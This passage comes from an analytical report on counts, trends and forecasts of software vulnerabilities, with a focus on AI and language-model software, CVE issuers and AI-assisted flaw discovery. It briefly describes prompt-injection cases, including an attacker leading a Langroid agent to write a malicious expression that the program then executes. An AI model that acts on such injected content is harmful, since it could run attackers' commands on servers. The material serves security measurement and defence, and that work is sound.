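Academic researchers have worked with smaller samples, which they could partly check by hand. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched the security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai", "langchain" and "mcp". They found 295 advisories for 133 packages. After reading the packages' documentation, they judged that 33 of the packages, which accounted for 35 advisories (about 12%), had nothing to do with language models.

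Code injection was the most frequent type of flaw, with 24 occurrences, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation with 22 each. Cross-site scripting, path traversal (reading or writing files outside the permitted folder) and several ways of exhausting a server's resources were less frequent. Shifat and colleagues found no new type of programming mistake specific to language models. About 20% of the advisories were critical.

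They then labelled 100 advisories for packages with a definite or possible link to language models, using OWASP's list of ten risks for language-model applications. Two people labelled each advisory independently and agreed well. Supply-chain risks applied to 44%, excessive agency (a model with more permissions or freedom than it should have) to 20% and prompt injection to 18%. More than a third had several labels. One advisory, for the package spacy-llm, is officially classed as code injection. This is accurate, but the attack goes through the templates from which the program builds its prompts, and an analyst who reads only the weakness type would not learn that a language model was involved.

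Many flaws in AI software come from packages that its developers did not write. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, collected the code of 52 open language models from GitHub. The code used 482 Python packages, from general file-reading tools to the machine-learning framework PyTorch. The security company Snyk's database listed 890 vulnerabilities in these packages. Of the repositories with a file listing their required packages, 75.8% included at least one vulnerable version.

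The share of models open to attack may be lower than three-quarters, because a project may never call the faulty function and much of the code comes from research projects that few people run as a public service. Eleven per cent of the packages appeared in more than ten of the 52 repositories, so a single flaw in one of them could affect many models. Liu and colleagues found that maintainers had merged changes related to vulnerabilities in only nine of the repositories (17.3%).

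For trend analysis, the most useful result from Liu and colleagues is that half of the vulnerabilities stayed undisclosed for more than 56.2 months after the release of the first affected version. A rise in records this year can therefore reflect programming mistakes made almost five years ago. They compare this delay with 39 months for Python packages in general, but that figure comes from an older study. Later data are more likely to include flaws that take a long time to surface, so part of the difference may be due to the dates of the two studies.

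### Flaws that pass through the model

Ma and colleagues examined how many attacks need a language model to work. They gathered 2,888 vulnerabilities from three public databases, all in 230 open-source components listed by the bug bounty platform huntr. Five security researchers traced the path of each attack, starting with the text or file that the attacker controls. They found 41 vulnerabilities that can be exploited only if a model writes, chooses or passes on something harmful. Another 75 were in software built around language models but did not depend on a model's actions.

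In one of the 41 cases, an attacker gets an agent built with the Langroid framework to write a malicious expression into a query plan. The program evaluates the expression and may run the attacker's commands on the server. In 20 cases, the program executes code or an expression that the model generated. In seven, it runs a database query from the model, and in another seven, the model selects a tool's action or fills in its details. In the remaining seven, the program displays or interprets the model's output unsafely.

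Ma and colleagues report that 21 of these 41 flaws (51.2%) are critical, and that 65.9% belong to four types of injection or code execution. The critical share is higher than for other flaws, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the difference. In the abstract, the share is 15.5 points higher than for other flaws in language-model software and 30.3 points higher than for conventional software, while in the main text the differences are 28.8 and 35.1 points. The sample is also small. Even if the 41 flaws were a random sample, the true critical share could be anywhere between about 36% and 66%.

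These results are more compatible than they first appear. Shifat and colleagues started from packages and counted most of what their search found, while Ma and colleagues started from the mechanism of the attack and kept 1.4% of their records. An earlier dataset that Ma and colleagues cite had a similar share, 11 cases out of 1,229. A group this small can have an unusually high share of critical vulnerabilities without changing the overall share much. If 11.1% of ordinary AI vulnerabilities are critical, as among Trend Micro's scored records, adding a group that makes up 1.4% of the total and has a critical share of 51.2% raises the overall share to only 11.7%.

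The choice of sample also affects how rare such flaws appear. Shifat and colleagues labelled 18 of their 100 advisories as involving prompt injection, a far higher share than 1.4%. The advisories were all from 2025 or later, and most concerned packages built directly around language models. Ma and colleagues included every recorded flaw in a broad list of components, but excluded cases with insufficient evidence of the model's role.

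The high severity is probably also due in part to which flaws get recorded, since a merely strange answer seldom gets a CVE record. In nearly half of the 41 cases, the program runs the model's answer as code, and flaws that let an attacker run code get high CVSS scores whether or not a model is involved.

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. The Langroid flaw is officially classified as code injection, so a count by weakness type groups it with conventional flaws. Repair attempts show a difference between such flaws and conventional ones. Ma and colleagues had AI agents attempt repairs in 20 combinations of agent and model, and the success rate averaged 10.8% lower for the flaws in their dataset than for conventional ones. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the tests for stopping the attack or the tests for keeping the program working, but not both.

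Most recorded AI vulnerabilities are ordinary software flaws that ordinary methods can find and fix. The few that pass through a model need separate treatment, and analysts will usually have to read the records to identify them.

### Counts for 2026

Kaspersky (2026), another company that sells security products, announced in August that vulnerabilities in AI services had "surged tenfold in the first half of 2026". The comparison is between the second quarter of 2026, when Kaspersky recorded 935 vulnerabilities, and the fourth quarter of 2025, when the tenfold increase implies it recorded about 94. Critical vulnerabilities rose almost fivefold to 119, so their share of the total fell from roughly a quarter to 12.7%, and most of the additional vulnerabilities were less serious.

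Kaspersky's full report, *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026*, defines AI vulnerabilities loosely. It refers to language models, AI tools and "plugins with similar functionality", but does not explain how the analysts decided what to include. One product, the agent program OpenClaw, had more than 200 CVE records in that quarter alone, which would be over a fifth of the 935 it counted if Kaspersky included them all. Flaws of an undetermined type have ranked first in every quarter since the start of 2025, so the data is of limited use for studying causes. Among the known types, weak access control, faulty authentication and injection are the most common.

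Kaspersky's *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q4 2025* took its general statistics from the CVE list. The later report also draws on GitHub's advisories and a Russian government database, and warns that figures for earlier periods may differ from those published before. This suggests that Kaspersky recalculated the old quarters. If so, the tenfold rise is based on comparable figures, though numbers combined from the two reports may not be comparable.

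The number of vulnerabilities in all software was rising at the same time. Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, according to Greig's *Google* (2026), an article for The Record. Although the periods and sources differ, a general doubling can explain only a small part of a tenfold rise. In the third quarter, Kaspersky's own total for all software was 2.9 times that of a year earlier, according to *Число критических уязвимостей в III квартале 2026 г. выросло в 2,5 раза* (2026), an article from the Russian technology news site CNews.

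Two newer counts of AI vulnerabilities appeared in November. One, from Kaspersky's annual review, put the number found in AI services since the start of 2025 at more than 2,500, according to CNews' *Горизонт планирования сокращается* (2026). If the definition stayed the same, the second quarter of 2026 accounted for up to 37% of that total.

The Russian security company Solar found 46 vulnerabilities in AI services in the third quarter of 2026, up from 15 a year earlier, according to CNews' *ГК «Солар»: в ИИ-сервисах на 200% выросло количество уязвимостей* (2026). Its report covers network vulnerabilities in tools such as Langflow, MLflow and n8n. AI services accounted for 7% of the network vulnerabilities Solar tracked, up from 5% in the previous quarter.

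| Count | Period | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend Micro | 2025 | CVE records for AI hardware, frameworks and applications | 2,130 |
| Kaspersky | Second quarter of 2026 | Flaws in language models, AI tools and plugins | 935 |
| Solar, as reported by CNews | Third quarter of 2026 | Network flaws in AI services and tools | 46 |
| Expel | All years, to August 2026 | CVE records for the products of 50 AI vendors | Over 1,250 |

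Differences in definition affect these numbers far more than a year of growth does. Trend Micro's figure for 2025 averages 532 a quarter, while Kaspersky's figure for the last quarter of that year is about 94. Comparing Trend Micro's 2025 average with Kaspersky's 935 would suggest a rise of 76%, and comparing it with Solar's 46 would suggest a steep fall. Only a series from one source with one definition can show a trend, and both Kaspersky's and Solar's series are rising.

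### How many of them do attackers use?

Expel tried to separate the dangerous records from the rest by examining ten AI tools in detail. It concluded that the "actual AI exploitation risk is only at 4.2%". This figure appears to be based on 33 CVEs with what Expel calls exploit evidence. Those 33 are 2.6% of the 1,250 CVEs that Expel tracks and 4.3% of the 770 that its table lists for the ten tools, so the 4.2% probably refers to the ten tools, with slightly different totals.

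Even for those tools, the figure is a poor estimate of how often attackers exploit AI vulnerabilities. Expel lists six CVEs for Langflow and three for each of the other nine tools. A search for every exploited flaw would be unlikely to find the same number in nine different products, so Expel appears to have selected the most important cases. Its evidence includes reports of real attacks, but also published demonstrations and EPSS scores, and one of the listed flaws in Anthropic's Claude Code has an EPSS score of 0.97%. The 33 CVEs may therefore include flaws that nobody has attacked and omit others that attackers have exploited.

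The KEV catalogue has stricter criteria for inclusion. Expel found 11 AI-related entries in it up to 19 August 2026, less than 1% of the CVEs it tracks. CISA added one in 2025 and the other ten between March and August 2026. Six of the 11 concern Langflow, a program for building AI workflows by dragging blocks on a screen, so this small series depends heavily on one product.

The list of 11 should not include the entry for Trivy, a security scanner that is not itself an AI system. It should include CVE-2025-68613, which CISA added in March 2026. That flaw is in n8n, one of the ten tools that Expel examined, and Expel ranks it first among n8n's vulnerabilities. Ray is on the list, but for a different flaw from the one exploited in the two ShadowRay campaigns.

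## How can a real trend be told from a change in counting?

A count of recorded vulnerabilities can rise because software has more flaws, because people search harder, or because more of the flaws they find get recorded. Trend Micro's count of AI vulnerabilities shows a clear case of harder searching. It jumped from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, after Google audited its machine-learning framework, TensorFlow. Trend Micro calls the jump "artificial". The flaws were already in the code, and users who installed the fixes were safer after the audit.

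The count stayed high after 2021, at 569 in 2022 and 692 in 2023. Trend Micro also attributes the prominence of framework flaws in those two years to Google's audits. The auditing may have continued, or flaws in other software may have kept the count up. Excluding 2021 as a one-off would still leave the high counts in later years unexplained.

### Other causes of a false trend

Researchers look for vulnerabilities where there is money or prestige. The hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin included AI infrastructure for the first time in 2025, and Trend Micro predicted more findings in such software throughout 2026 because new contest categories had led to more findings before. A rise in vulnerability records for AI infrastructure in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the software became less secure.

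Backfill, which assigns new identifiers to already known flaws, adds records dated this year for flaws from earlier years. New CNAs can also raise the count by publishing flaws that previously would not have reached the CVE list. If a new CNA only takes over records that MITRE would have issued, its count rises, MITRE's falls and the total stays the same.

Some CNAs assign identifiers almost automatically. Google's threat researchers warn that this can inflate the raw count, according to IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte*. They give the example of the Linux kernel, which had about 5,000 records between January 2025 and August 2026 but no observed zero-day attacks (those that exploit a flaw before the supplier knows about it).

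An analyst can also create a trend by widening the definition. If "agent" joins the list of search terms in 2025 and nobody searches the older records again, agent flaws will seem to begin in 2025.

Growth in the number of products is harder to classify as a real trend or a change in counting. If developers publish three times as many agent tools, and the tools are no less safe on average, the count of vulnerabilities still triples. But a company that installs several of them has more to protect, so its own risk may well have risen.

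### Which organisations added the records?

The quickest way to check a rise in vulnerability records is to split it by the organisation that issued them. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) did this for all software, comparing January to April 2026 with the same months of 2025.

| Issuer | Jan–Apr 2025 | Jan–Apr 2026 | Change | Gamblin's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 785 | 4,313 | +3,528 | Larger team, backfill of old advisories |
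| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 | +811 | Identifiers for flaws that no other CNA had claimed |
| VulDB | 1,419 | 2,210 | +791 | More reports from its community |
| Linux kernel | 804 | 1,022 | +218 | Steady growth |
| Chrome | 52 | 252 | +200 | More frequent disclosures |
| Mozilla | 73 | 176 | +103 | Partly AI-assisted search |
| Patchstack | 3,219 | 1,828 | −1,391 | Fewer disclosures for WordPress plugins |
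| MITRE | 1,823 | 1,293 | −530 | Suppliers issue their own records |

The eight issuers together published 3,730 more records than a year earlier, and GitHub's increase equals 95% of that. The other seven rose from 7,416 to 7,618, or by 2.7%. Five of them added 2,123 records, while Patchstack and MITRE published 1,921 fewer. These rises and falls are not good evidence of a change in safety. When a supplier starts issuing its own records instead of going through MITRE, for example, MITRE's count falls even though the supplier has not repaired anything.

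Gamblin concludes that the list now covers more of the flaws that already existed, particularly in open-source libraries. He expects fewer than 1% of the additional records from GitHub and VulnCheck in 2026 to be in the KEV catalogue or have an EPSS score above 10%. That supports his view that the extra volume adds little urgent work, though a flaw can take months to be added to the catalogue.

It is uncertain how much of GitHub's increase is backfill. AppSec Adventures' *The First CVE Wave* reports that GitHub has confirmed the increase is spread over many reporters and projects. It summarizes an analysis by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and also issues CVE records. The spread makes a single large audit, as with TensorFlow, an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out backfill, because GitHub's old advisories also came from many reporters. A better test would be to compare the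 date of each CVE record with the date GitHub first published the advisory. A gap of a year or more would point to backfill, and a gap of a few days to a new finding.

Later data show an increase too broad for backfill at one database to explain on its own. *SoK*, a 2026 preprint by Lbath, Suri and colleagues at NIST and two universities, reports 39,638 CVE records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. GitHub's 3,528 extra records up to April make up 7% of that increase, although its backfill may have continued afterward. Six issuers (GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft) contributed two-thirds of the increase, but counts also rose at about two-thirds of the largest issuers and in every class of flaw.

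### How much of the growth comes from AI-found vulnerabilities?

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, offers the most direct evidence. It takes part in Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to let selected organisations search for flaws with its Claude Mythos model. Gamblin reports that Mozilla fixed 22 flaws found by Anthropic's models in Firefox 148, and 271 found by a newer model in Firefox 150. Yet Mozilla published only 176 CVE records from January to April. Even if every record described an AI-found flaw, 117 of the 293 flaws would have had no record of their own by the end of April. Some records may have come later, and a supplier can also cover several related errors with one record. The number of AI-found flaws can therefore grow much faster than the number of CVE records.

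A keyword search for an AI company's name can also mix vulnerabilities in AI systems with those found by AI. In April 2026, VulnCheck found 75 records that mentioned Anthropic, of which 40 credited its researchers and one explicitly named Glasswing. Хакер's *Исследователи пытаются понять, сколько уязвимостей обнаружила Claude Mythos* (2026) explains that the other 35 described flaws in Anthropic's own tools and in third-party integrations.

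*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic as of 9 November, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published so far that year. Days later, VulnCheck's Josh Bressers told The Register that AI-assisted search was driving "a majority of what we're seeing" (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). These statements can both be true, because the first counts only CVEs attributed to Anthropic and Bressers was describing AI-assisted search in general.

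Anthropic is only one of many finders that use AI, and most of what it finds has no CVE record yet. By 2 November, its open-source work had produced 37,966 findings, of which it had reported 5,087 to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's reading of these figures against Anthropic's dashboard. VulnCheck counts 217 fixes because that many entries have the status "fixed", but maintainers had released fixes for 629 of the reported findings. Not all the findings are confirmed vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's true-positive rate of 94.2% applies only to the 6,376 (about 17%) that outside firms had checked.

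Disclosure delays also hide flaws. Finders usually keep a flaw secret for 90 days or until a patch is available, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic added 11,813 of its findings, nearly a third, between 8 September and 2 November, so under that practice most of these would still be secret even if they were reported immediately. Glasswing's partners also search their own software, and Anthropic's open-source figures don't show those findings. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws across the whole project.

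Large suppliers also have their own AI tools, and may credit their staff with the flaws these tools find. *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its regular update in July 2026, compared with 309 a year earlier. Google fixed 433 flaws in a Chrome update, 401 of which it had found itself, compared with 11 in an equivalent update. Chrome's engineering director attributed the scale to better AI models and a corresponding investment. More money for security work might have produced some of the increase without AI.

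Lbath and colleagues found 2,290 records from the first ten months of 2026 that credit an AI system, up from 268 in the whole of 2025. They treat this number, between 2.4% and 2.8% of each quarter's records, as a lower bound. The CVE list grew by 50,111 records between the two ten-month periods. For Bressers to be right that AI search caused more than half of that growth, at least 25,056 of the 2026 records would have to describe AI-found flaws. That would mean that for every record that credits an AI system, about ten others describe AI-found flaws without crediting one.

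That is plausible, since only 43% of the 2026 records name any finder, let alone a tool. Indirect evidence also suggests a large effect. Suppliers' records for their own software rose 2.8-fold in 2026, after growing at most 1.3-fold in any year from 2019 to 2025, while records from third-party issuers rose 1.6-fold. Suppliers always had access to their own code, so a likely reason for the jump is a change in how they search it. Lbath and colleagues draw the same inference but do not determine how much of the increase is due to AI.

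They also report that first-time finders received 70% of the credits in 2026, up from 51% in 2025, and suggest that AI has opened the field to newcomers. This evidence is weaker because if GitHub backfills an advisory from 2022, the person who reported it may appear as a first-time finder in 2026.

Google Threat Intelligence Group is more confident, and its *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) describes AI as "measurably changing the pace of vulnerability discovery". Monthly disclosures in its data doubled between January and August, but the group acknowledges that public data undercount AI-found vulnerabilities. CVE records have no standard tag for them, and cloud providers often fix such flaws without requesting an identifier, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The group can therefore measure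 the doubling but not how much AI contributed to it.

Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably found by AI allow an attacker to run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Google attributes this difference largely to researchers pointing AI agents at critical infrastructure. Lbath and colleagues' comparison supports this explanation, because among records from the same issuers, those crediting an AI system were rated high or critical about as often as the others.

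Three kinds of evidence would narrow the uncertainty. The simplest is a standard field in the CVE record for the tool that found the flaw. Suppliers could also publish how many flaws their teams found with and without AI, and how much work went into each search. The hardest to get is an estimate of how many AI-found flaws people would have found in the same year anyway, though duplicates give a hint. Anthropic's public ledger marks 1,654 of its 7,349 entries as duplicates, and VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending.

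Counts of exploited flaws are a better guide to danger than counts of disclosures, but they also differ from one another. Google observed 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025. Business Standard found no rise in the KEV catalogue by late July. VulnCheck's catalogue had 1,363 entries for 2026 by mid-November, nearly ten times Google's figure, and the extra months can't explain so large a gap.

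### How definitions change the count

Counts of AI vulnerabilities differ even more widely. In *State of AI Vulnerability 2025*, an article from the security company Fluency, Jordan (2025) found four AI-related CVEs in 2024. He contrasts this with a count of more than 400 by Wallarm, which sells security for APIs (interfaces between programs). He says Wallarm included almost anything connected with an API.

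| Count | What it includes | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | AI frameworks and their implementations, without secondary tools | 4 | 13, part of the year |
| Wallarm, as reported by Jordan | Almost any API-related flaw, in Jordan's description | Over 400 | Not given |
| Trend Micro | AI hardware, frameworks and applications | 1,583 | 2,130 |
| Google | AI-related software | Not given | Under 576 |

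The table omits Expel's count of more than 1,250 because that count covers all years up to August 2026 and selects products by vendor. Google's figure for 2025 is its total of 2,076 flaws up to August minus the more than 1,500 disclosed in 2026. For 2024, the largest count in the table is almost 400 times the smallest.

Fluency's count is probably narrower than its own definition. For 2024, it includes only prompt injection flaws, although frameworks such as TensorFlow are within its scope. The 2025 list doesn't follow the definition strictly either, since it contains a WordPress plugin and ASUS AI Suite 3, a utility for the company's motherboards. Jordan's table of flaw types adds up to 14 instead of 13 because one flaw in the Cursor code editor appears under two types. In a count this small, one such decision changes the total by 8%.

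The choice of definition also affects the growth rate. Fluency's count had more than tripled before the end of 2025, while Trend Micro's rose by 35% over the full year. Google's monthly average rose nearly fourfold, from under 48 in 2025 to over 187 in the first eight months of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that 782 of the 2026 flaws, more than half, were in programs that coordinate agents. A definition that gives more weight to hardware would show slower growth for the same period.

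To compare Trend Micro's count with the others, readers might try to remove the graphics hardware. Dropping every record with a hardware label leaves 2,959, but this also drops flaws that Trend Micro labelled as both hardware and something else, such as a flaw in NVIDIA software for serving models. An analyst studying frameworks and applications would want to keep those.

The other seven categories add up to 5,077, which counts some flaws more than once. The number of flaws with at least one label other than hardware is therefore between 2,959 and 5,077. It is 2,959 if no hardware record has a second label, and 5,077 if each of the 2,118 surplus labels belongs to a different hardware record. Finding the true number would require checking the individual records.

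The overlap also weakens Trend Micro's argument that growth in 2025 was real because it was broad. If researchers concentrated on a few products whose flaws fall under several categories, all of those categories would grow together.

### Ways to make counts comparable

One remedy is to track a fixed panel of products. Suppose that 50 AI products had 200 recorded flaws in 2025 and 230 in 2026, and that 40 products new in 2026 had another 120. The total rises by 75%, but the panel's count rises by only 15%, because most of the added flaws are in the new products. A panel goes out of date, and attackers may prefer the newest tools, so the analyst should publish the newcomers as a separate series and renew the panel regularly. Counting flaws in both the old and new panels for one year lets the analyst link their counts.

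The same approach works for issuers. Lbath and colleagues reweighted the records to match the 2025 mix of issuers and found that the share rated high or critical still rose in 2026. A change in who publishes records therefore cannot explain that rise.

Rates correct for growth in the amount of software. Trend Micro's count of flaws in agentic AI rose from 74 to 263 in 2025. If the number of agent products had grown from 100 to 400, flaws per product would have fallen from 0.74 to 0.66. A rate per product is better for judging how carefully developers work, while a rate per deployment is better for estimating how many organisations are exposed. Neither rate is easy to calculate for AI. Download figures include automatic downloads by test systems, and outsiders rarely know how many customers use a hosted assistant.

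Counting vulnerabilities by discovery date instead of publication date removes most of the effect of backfill and delayed disclosure. Gamblin's figures use publication dates, and he warns that the number of newly discovered flaws is growing more slowly than his counts. If the discovery date is unknown, the date of the earliest public notice is a reasonable substitute. A GitHub advisory from 2023 that gets a CVE identifier in 2026 would then count in 2023.

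Counting flaws by report date produces an apparent decline in the last few months of any chart, because recently discovered flaws are still secret. In the coordinated disclosures that Lbath and colleagues sampled, the yearly median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days. It is safer to leave out the most recent months, or to mark them as incomplete and revise them later.

An analyst should plot at least the largest issuers separately, because a total can hide a change at one of them. Where the records allow it, the analyst should also separate flaws that suppliers found themselves from those that outsiders reported. If agent flaws rise only in GitHub's records, the analyst should first check whether something changed at GitHub. If they rise at several issuers and also in a fixed panel, a change in counting is a less likely explanation, though researchers everywhere may still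 be searching harder.

### How uncertain are small counts?

Even with consistent rules, small counts vary by chance. The usual starting point is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady rate. Its variance equals its mean, so a count of 74 has a standard deviation of about √74, or 8.6. For a rise from a to b, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio is:

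(b / a) × exp(± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

For Trend Micro's agentic flaws, the ratio is 263 / 74 = 3.6, and the interval runs from about 2.7 to 4.6. The interval shows which changes in the underlying rate are compatible with the two counts. It does not measure sampling error, because the records are a complete list of what the classifier found. It also does not account for misclassified records or the counting changes described above.

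Vulnerability records are also not independent of one another. A researcher who finds one flaw in an agent often finds several more in the same code, and the supplier publishes them together. On 25 March 2026, Patchstack, the Linux kernel team and Apple together issued 451 of the day's 619 CVE records. Gamblin's weekly totals average 1,085 with a standard deviation of 346, whereas independent events would give about 33. Growth over the four months explains part of that spread, and batch publication probably explains much of the rest.

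If flaws always arrived in independent batches of five, the 263 agentic flaws would be about 53 separate events, and the 74 would be about 15. The variance would be five times the mean, so the term under the square root would need multiplying by five. The table shows this adjustment for three of Trend Micro's categories and for Solar's quarterly count of network flaws in AI services.

| Series | Counts | Ratio | 95% interval if independent | 95% interval with batches of five |
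|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model tools | 419 to 756 | 1.8 | 1.6 to 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| Agentic AI | 74 to 263 | 3.6 | 2.7 to 4.6 | 2.0 to 6.3 |
| AI supply chain | 26 to 52 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.2 | 0.7 to 5.7 |
| Solar's AI services | 15 to 46 | 3.1 | 1.7 to 5.5 | 0.8 to 11.3 |

The rise in agentic flaws is too large to be chance under either assumption. If the flaws came in batches of five, the doubling in supply-chain flaws and the tripling in Solar's count would no longer be distinguishable from no change. The formula is rough with so few batches, but it shows that a percentage change is hard to interpret without the underlying counts.

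Real batches vary in size, and the large ones widen the interval more than the average batch size suggests. An analyst with access to the records can estimate the interval by grouping flaws that share a product and a publication date, then repeatedly drawing groups at random and recalculating the ratio. Recalculating the ratio without the largest group is also useful. If a single audit had produced 100 of the 263 agentic flaws, the ratio without those flaws would be 2.2.

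## How are future numbers forecast, and how accurate have the forecasts been?

Analysts can estimate future vulnerability numbers from past counts made under fixed rules. Suppliers need these estimates to decide how many people should check reports and write fixes, and security teams need them to plan how many records they will have to read. The best-known forecasts cover the whole CVE list. Forecasts for AI vulnerabilities use much less data, so the accuracy of past CVE forecasts helps readers judge how far to trust the AI ones.

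### Extending a series

The simplest forecast repeats the latest count, but it then follows every chance rise and fall. Exponential smoothing reduces this problem by keeping a running level and moving it part of the way towards each new count:

new level = α × latest count + (1 − α) × old level

The forecaster chooses α between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, the latest month has half the weight, the month before it a quarter, and so on. The following example uses Gamblin's CVE counts for early 2026, with January's 4,283 records as the starting level.

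| Month | Count | Calculation | New level |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 4,420 | 0.5 × 4,420 + 0.5 × 4,283 | 4,352 |
| March | 5,930 | 0.5 × 5,930 + 0.5 × 4,352 | 5,141 |
| April | 5,660 | 0.5 × 5,660 + 0.5 × 5,141 | 5,400 |

In this basic version, the forecast is 5,400 for May and every later month. When a series keeps rising, the level lags behind it. An α of 0.9 would have raised the May forecast to 5,672, but the forecasts would also have followed chance variation more closely. Forecasters usually pick the α that would have produced the smallest errors on past data.

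Fuller versions also smooth the slope, so the forecast can continue to rise. They smooth a repeating pattern too, which forecasters need when they work with daily counts. This is because CNAs published 42.8% of the records from January to April 2026 on Tuesdays and Wednesdays and 8.1% at weekends.

ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), the other common method, has three parts. The autoregressive part predicts the next count from the last few counts. The integrated part subtracts each month's count from the next month's and works with the changes, which helps when a series keeps rising. The moving-average part uses the errors of recent forecasts, so if the last two were too low, the next can be higher. The forecaster has to decide how many past counts, rounds of subtraction and past errors to include. AutoARIMA software makes that choice by comparing many combinations.

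### Intervals and errors

Forecasters add a prediction interval to show how far off a forecast might be. A 90% interval should contain the outcome nine times out of ten. Suppose the errors in past one-month forecasts had a standard deviation of 500 records. If the errors follow a bell curve, the 90% interval around a forecast of 5,400 extends 1.645 × 500, or about 822, in each direction, from 4,578 to 6,222. The actual count for May 2026 was 6,824, which is above that range. The interval is reliable only if future errors resemble past ones.

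Annual totals are hard to bound because the error depends on whether monthly errors cancel out. If each month's forecast is off by about 500 and the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error for 12 months is about 500 × √12, or 1,732. If every month misses in the same direction, the error is about 6,000. Errors in vulnerability forecasts tend to run in one direction, because a new issuer or search tool affects every month after it appears.

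Analysts often score forecasts by their mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). They divide each forecast's error by the actual count, ignore the sign, and average the results. Gamblin reports a MAPE of 30.6% for a monthly forecast series from February 2026, and the same figure can be calculated from his four monthly values.

| Month | Forecast | Actual | Miss | Miss as a share of the actual count |
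|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3,338 | 4,283 | 945 | 22.1% |
| February | 3,320 | 4,420 | 1,100 | 24.9% |
| March | 3,651 | 5,930 | 2,279 | 38.4% |
| April | 3,564 | 5,660 | 2,096 | 37.0% |
| Average | | | | 30.6% |

Dividing the same misses by the forecasts would give an average error of 45.7%, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret an error rate. The usual denominator, the actual count, also favours low forecasts. Predicting 50 when the actual count is 100 gives an error of 50%, but predicting 100 when the actual count is 50 gives an error of 100%. A positive forecast that is too low can never have an error above 100%, however large the actual count is. If the actual count is zero, as for MCP servers in Trend Micro's 2024 data, the percentage error is undefined.

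### FIRST's forecast for 2026

FIRST (2026), the association of incident response teams, published its annual forecast on 11 February. The median was 59,427 new CVEs, meaning that FIRST considered the actual number equally likely to be higher or lower, and the 90% interval ran from 30,012 to 117,673.

FIRST cited its previous forecast as evidence of reliability. The yearly predictions had a MAPE of 7.48%, and the figure for the last quarter of 2025 was 4.96%. These small errors are weak evidence for the accuracy of the 2026 forecast, because FIRST has since changed its model. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) attributes the 2025 results to the new method. But Éireann Leverett, who leads FIRST's forecasting team, said in Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026) that FIRST reviewed its methodology after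 the 2025 count passed the top of its forecast range on 31 December and ended at 49,972.

Whether that earlier range failed depends on whose count is used. The Stack reports Gamblin's total for 2025 as 48,185, which is 1,787 lower than FIRST's and inside the range. A forecast should therefore name the database it will be checked against and the date of the check.

Leverett described the new intervals as asymmetric, because the number of publications is more likely to rise from one year to the next than to fall. In the published figures, the upper bound is 1.98 times the median and the median is 1.98 times the lower bound, so the interval is symmetric in ratios, though not in absolute numbers. This makes sense for a quantity that tends to grow by percentages.

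If the model assumed a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve applied to logarithms, these bounds imply about a one-in-three chance of fewer than 50,000 CVEs in 2026 and about a one-in-ten chance of more than 100,000. FIRST nevertheless announced that 2026 "will be the first year to exceed 50,000". Leverett put the chance of exceeding 118,000 at 10%, but a 90% interval normally leaves 5% at each end, so he may have given the combined chance for both ends.

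### The 46% that wasn't

By May, Gamblin had reported that the CVE list was running 46.3% above forecast, with 20,293 records from January to April against an expected 13,873. But the monthly series he used adds up to 43,757 for the year, not the 59,427 that FIRST announced. He describes 43,757 as FIRST's February forecast, which contradicts that announcement. It may come from a separate monthly model.

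News coverage then combined the two baselines. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) gives the 46.3% overshoot next to the median of 59,427. These figures are inconsistent, since a total 46.3% above that median would be about 87,000, while 66,000 is 11% above it.

Spreading the published median over the year in the same proportions as the monthly series gives a fairer comparison. The forecast for January to April is then 18,841 records. The actual count was 7.7% higher, so the median was still a good forecast at the end of April.

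The forecast failed in the following months. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts records in the CVE Program's own repository, and its monthly figures for January to April differ from Gamblin's by no more than ten records. In its count, monthly additions rose from 5,650 records in April to 17,004 in October. If September's records were spread evenly over the month, the year's total passed 59,427 around 5 September.

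Epoch AI's counts add up to 100,928 by 21 November, 70% above the median. Other sources reached 100,000 at slightly different times. Cornelißen reports 100,222 from VulnCheck on 13 November and 97,664 from the statistics site CVE.ICU the next morning. The difference is less than five days of publications at November's rate, too small to change the assessment of any forecast. A later article, Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026), puts the count 114% above the total for all of 2025, which implies about 103,000, but also gives a total of "over 95,000". At least one of these figures must be out of date, so Epoch AI's is safer to use.

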